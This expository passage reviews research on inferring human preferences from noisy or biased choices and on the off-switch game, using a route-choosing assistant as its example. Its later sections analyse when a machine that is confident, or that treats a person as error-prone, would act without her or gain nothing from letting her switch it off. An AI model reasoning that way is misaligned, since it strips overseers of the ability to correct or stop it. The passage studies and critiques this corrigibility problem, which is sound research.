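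The simulations used 20 random environments, each with ten situations and two actions, and 64 possible reward functions. They covered eight kinds of bias at various strengths, and the observer knew exactly which bias it faced. For seven of the eight, the observer made better inferences from biased behaviour than from rational behaviour at one or more strengths, and optimism helped most. The exception was a bias in how people weigh gains and losses. The comparison favours the biases because it uses the best strength of each, so it shows that a known bias can be informative but not that people's actual biases usually are.

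If the observer treated a biased person as merely noisy, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. Knowing the type of bias but not its exact strength was still better than treating it as noise.

### Measuring how noisy people are

A less ambitious approach keeps softmax but estimates β. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues compared this with the common practice of setting β to 1. They gave simulated people four known goals and estimated β from five responses for each. They then used five more responses to infer an unknown goal. The responses were demonstrations, comparisons between two paths, or decisions about when to stop a robot, and each type could have its own β.

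Estimating β helped most when people made many mistakes. It also helped when the mistakes came from short-sightedness or from caring only about the best moment of an experience, although softmax describes neither bias correctly. It didn't help when the mistakes came from optimism. An observer who knew the true bias often did much better than one who only estimated β.

Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose route A is better by two minutes and the commuter takes B once. Under the true reward function, this choice has a 12 percent chance if the observer assumes β = 1. If it assumes β = 5, the chance is about 1 in 22,000, so a single slip nearly rules out the truth. Ghosal and colleagues also argue that underestimating β is safe when people make no mistakes, because the true reward function still fits their choices best. Their proof omits the denominator of the softmax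 rule. With the denominator included, a reward function that exaggerates the differences between options fits mistake-free choices even better than the true one. The claim that underestimation does less harm therefore rests mainly on the simulations.

If the assistant assumes too high a β, it mistakes uncertainty for near-indifference. With β = 5, the seven-to-three split implies that A is better by only ten seconds. Too low a β exaggerates the difference and leads to unnecessary messages. In the opening example, where a missed report is five times as bad as a useless one, it is also safer to assume a β that is too low than one that is too high.

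Ghosal and colleagues then tested seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five goals. Demonstrations were hard because the controls were slippery, and comparisons were easy. Estimating β improved the inferences from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Estimating β helped particularly when the program could choose which type of question to ask. In the simulations, comparisons were more informative at low β and demonstrations at high β, so a program with the wrong β may choose the less informative type.

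Seven people is a very small sample, and the method requires people to pursue a goal that the experimenter gives them. When the commuter is trying to reach the office as fast as possible, her mistakes would show how well she judges travel times, not how well she knows whether she likes scenery.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) replace the model of the noise with limits, set by the observer, on how much reward each demonstrator could be losing. The observer keeps every reward function that respects all the limits. If the commuter loses at most 0.3 minutes a trip, her seven-to-three split means that A is better by at most one minute or B by at most 0.43. If she could be losing six minutes a trip, A could be better by up to twenty minutes or B by up to 8.6.

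Kim and colleagues prove that in some cases their method can get arbitrarily close to the right set of reward functions, while softmax-based methods keep a fixed error. This requires the limits to be correct. The demonstrators' choices alone can never rule out total indifference, because a person who values everything equally loses nothing whatever she does, so Kim and colleagues add conditions to exclude such reward functions.

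### When a machine should let a person decide

The explanation an observer chooses also affects whether it should let people overrule it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this in "The Off-Switch Game" (2017). In the game, a machine is built to satisfy a person's preferences but doesn't know them exactly. It can act at once, do nothing, or propose an action and let the person approve it or switch the machine off.

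Suppose the assistant can now steer the car. It thinks that a new route has a 60 percent chance of being better for the commuter by ten units and a 40 percent chance of being worse by ten, depending on her tastes. Changing the route without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If she makes the right decision with probability q, letting her decide is worth

0.6 × 10 × q − 0.4 × 10 × (1 − q) = 10q − 4.

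| Chance that she decides correctly | Value of letting her decide | Gain over acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 4 |
| 90% | 5 | 3 |
| 70% | 3 | 1 |
| 60% | 2 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | −1 |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the machine should let her decide if she is more likely to be right than it is. If asking lowers the value of the outcome by one unit, she has to be right more than 70 percent of the time. A machine that is certain of her preferences gains nothing by asking, however good her judgment.

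*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves a general version in which the machine learns from a person's earlier choices. Letting her decide is always optimal if she makes no mistakes and the machine is uncertain about her preferences, and never optimal if she makes mistakes and the machine has no uncertainty. In 1,000 simulations where the machine learned from 30 noisy comparisons, a machine that kept only its single best estimate of her preferences never let her decide.

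The assistant's estimate of q depends on how it explains her past choices. If it attributes the seven-to-three split to a difference of 0.85 with β = 1, it expects her to be right more than 99.99 percent of the time when ten units are at stake, so letting her decide gains almost four units. If it attributes the split to a difference of twenty with β = 0.042, it expects her to be right only about 60 percent of the time. Asking her then gains almost nothing, and if asking had even a small downside, the assistant would act without her.

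The second estimate could be badly wrong. If she split her trips because she didn't know the travel times, that doesn't show that she misjudges her own tastes. The assistant should give her the travel times and let her decide.

### Incomplete preferences that look like noise

Benavoli and colleagues show that a person can also appear to make mistakes because she lacks a complete ranking. Suppose route A is six units better than route B for speed and six units worse for scenery, and the assistant makes her choose. She weights speed by w and scenery by 1 − w, so she takes A whenever w is above one half. If w varies from day to day with a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of about 0.095, she takes A on 70 percent of mornings.

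In general, let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be A's advantages by the two standards, t the average weight on the first and τ approximately the standard deviation of that weight. Then

P(A) ≈ Φ([tΔ₁ + (1 − t)Δ₂] / [τ × |Δ₁ − Δ₂|]),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The denominator acts as the amount of noise, and it is large when the two standards conflict. If A were better by half a unit on both speed and scenery, the weights wouldn't matter and she would take it every day. An observer who assumed the same noise for every pair would expect her to take it only 67 percent of the time. The Zurich students' choices roughly fit this pattern, since they rarely switched when one lottery was plainly better.

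In the off-switch game, a machine that wrongly treats a conflict between a person's two standards as error has less reason to let her decide, and no reason if it is certain of her preferences. But she never picks an option that is worse by both standards. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want people to be able to answer that they can't compare two options, and want machines to learn a separate utility function for each standard. They prove that with such a model, no alternative is better than letting her decide if she makes no mistakes. But acting without her may be neither better nor worse, and the model doesn't determine what the machine should do in that case.

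### Objections to the off-switch model

Garber and colleagues object that the person and the machine may have different beliefs about the world. The commuter might reject a detour because she hasn't heard about a crash, even if she and the assistant want the same thing. Benavoli and colleagues accept that this undermines their guarantees and leave the problem for future work.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues challenge the more basic assumption that AI should maximise the satisfaction of human preferences. Benavoli and colleagues don't fully endorse that assumption either, but they don't try to defend or replace it. Other critics doubt that a machine should assign precise probabilities when it has little information. Benavoli and colleagues reply that a machine can have precise probabilities about a person's incomplete preferences.

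The machine can also lose its reason to defer as it learns. If the assistant became 95 percent sure that the new route was better, it would gain by asking the commuter only if she were right more than 95 percent of the time. This makes sense for choosing a route, but it is a poor basis for an off switch, which people need most when a machine is confident and wrong.

Benavoli and colleagues propose giving obedience to shutdown commands strict priority over any gain on the task. The machine would then stop when told to, however poor it thought the person's judgment was. They acknowledge that strict priorities are harder to apply to vaguer rules. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a machine that gave absolute priority to "do not kill" might refuse to drive at all.
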